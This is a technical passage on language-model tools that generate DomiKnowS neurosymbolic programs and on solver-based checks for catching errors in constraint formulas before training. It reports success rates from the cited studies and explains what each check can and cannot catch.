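Language models can also write the rest of a DomiKnowS program. *Prompt2DeModel* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates the graph and its constraints through a conversation with GPT-3.5. The user describes the task, edits a list of concepts, checks a diagram of the graph and states each constraint in plain language. The model translates each constraint into standard first-order logic and then into DomiKnowS code. A parser reports errors, and the model tries to fix them.

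The intermediate step helped because GPT-3.5's training data included standard logic but hardly any DomiKnowS code. With four worked examples in the prompt, it raised the number of tasks with error-free constraints on the first try from 2 to 8 out of 14. Translating directly also reached 8, but only after corrections. "Error-free" here means only that the parser found no error, so a constraint could pass without expressing what the user meant. The user can check the logical version, but the program runs the code, and Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues assume that the two match.

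When two volunteers built seven tasks with the tool, four graphs were right without intervention, and one needed five corrections. Most of the constraints were correct. The tool sometimes detected an error in a constraint but couldn't repair it, usually because the model had used a logical operation that DomiKnowS doesn't support.

AgenticDomiKnowS, the 2026 successor by Nafar and colleagues, generates the complete program:

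1. The software retrieves the five most similar programs from a collection of 12 as examples.
2. One agent writes the graph and its constraints, a second runs the code, and a third reviews whether the graph matches the task description. Errors and objections go back to the first agent until the other two approve or it runs out of attempts.
3. A person sees the code, the review and the error log, and either approves the graph or explains in plain language what to change.
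4. Another agent writes the code that connects the data, with one automatic repair. The person can edit this code and then describes which field in the dataset belongs to which concept.
5. The software exports a notebook that the user can run.

Two annotators judged 36 generated graphs for each language model. They found 97% of Kimi K2's graphs correct, including some with harmless redundant constraints. Kimi K2 was too slow for an interactive website, so Nafar and colleagues chose GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, which produced correct graphs 86% of the time. Four of its five faulty graphs had syntax errors, and the fifth ran but had the wrong meaning.

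The complete workflow failed in 20 of 60 tests with minimal reasoning effort for the data code, 14 of 60 with low effort and 11 of 60 with medium. These tests used GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, so newer ones would probably fail less often. In the runs that Nafar and colleagues inspected by hand, running the program reliably exposed the remaining errors, except for graphs with the wrong meaning. Only the reviewing agent and the person can catch those.

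The user study provides little evidence about that safeguard. Three experienced DomiKnowS users and three newcomers attempted three tasks each and completed 17 of the 18 programs. But newcomers were told to skip optional feedback, and participants reported how many programs ran successfully, not whether the constraints were right. The constraints were also simple. One task had none, one had a two-level hierarchy of topics, and one restricted the order of tags in a sentence.

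### Checks before training

A developer can test a declaration before training any network. The quickest test is to check with a solver whether any combination of labels satisfies all the constraints. This test would have caught three of the formulas that smaller models wrote from detailed descriptions in auto-nesy-bench. It misses any error in the constraints that leaves at least one combination that satisfies them all.

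A stronger test is whether each label can be true in some admissible combination and false in another. The detailed description of ROAD-R that Bortolotti and colleagues gave to the models would fail it. The description requires anything that pushes an object to be a pedestrian, but its list of pairs that cannot occur together includes "pedestrian" and "pushing an object", so taken literally it doesn't allow anything to push an object. Two of the researchers had written the descriptions independently and reconciled them clause by clause, so careful reading evidently isn't enough.

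The developer should also look for labels that the formula never mentions. The formula qwen3-8b wrote for multiplying two digits left out 45 of the 102 labels, which were the numbers that are not the product of any two digits, such as 11 and 13. It therefore allowed a pair of images to have both 11 and 12 as its product.

To find redundant constraints, the solver looks for a combination that violates one constraint and satisfies all the others. If there is none, the constraint adds nothing. In ROAD-R, for example, "exactly one kind of agent" makes a separate rule against "car and bus" redundant. Redundancy is harmless for a solver, a layer or semantic loss, but a penalty based on product logic counts the repeated condition twice. Unexpected redundancy can reveal that another constraint is too strong. If a developer declared both the "and" and the "or" version of the driving rule, the correct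 one would be redundant. The check misses a wrong constraint that doesn't overlap with any other.

Testing the formula on labelled data is the best way to find out whether it is too strict. The 2% formula excluded most of the training labels, so this check would have exposed it immediately. When a label violates the formula, a person must still decide which of the two is wrong; ROAD-R dropped a rule that some of its annotations contradicted. The check can miss rare cases. If a formula wrongly excludes a situation that occurs in one frame in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 labelled frames contain no example. The check can't detect a formula that is only too permissive, because labels that satisfy the correct constraint also satisfy a weaker one. With distant supervision, the intermediate symbols may have no labels to test the formula on.

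Counting the admissible combinations can reveal that a formula is too permissive if the developer knows the right number from another source. A 4-by-4 Sudoku has 288 solutions, and the Warcraft map has 184 paths, so a count of 322 would have exposed the loops. Few practical tasks have a known total, and exact counting can be too slow for large formulas. The total can also be right when the formula is wrong. In a chest X-ray task, the number of findings present, out of four, determines one of five severity codes. Each of the 16 combinations of findings has one code, so a formula that assigns the wrong codes can still admit 16 combinations. Given the short description, olmo3-32b-think wrote such a formula, and the trained network's F1 was 0.00.

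Finally, the developer can read examples of what the formula admits and forbids. The most informative are pairs that differ in a single label, with one admitted and the other forbidden. With the mistaken driving rule, the solver would show that when the light is green and the road is blocked, a car may drive on but may not wait. Anybody who can drive would notice the error. Random examples work well when errors are common. About 43% of the combinations that the Warcraft formula admits contain a loop, so ten examples would almost certainly include one. If only one admitted combination in 1,000 is wrong, 50 examples have a 5% chance of including a wrong one. Combinations of 41 labels, as in ROAD-R, are also tiring to read.

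To find rarer errors, two people or two language models can write the formula separately, and a solver can search for a combination that only one version allows. A person then has to judge only that case. The solver will find any difference, however rare, but not a mistake that both versions share. Two formulas based on the same faulty description will probably share its faults.
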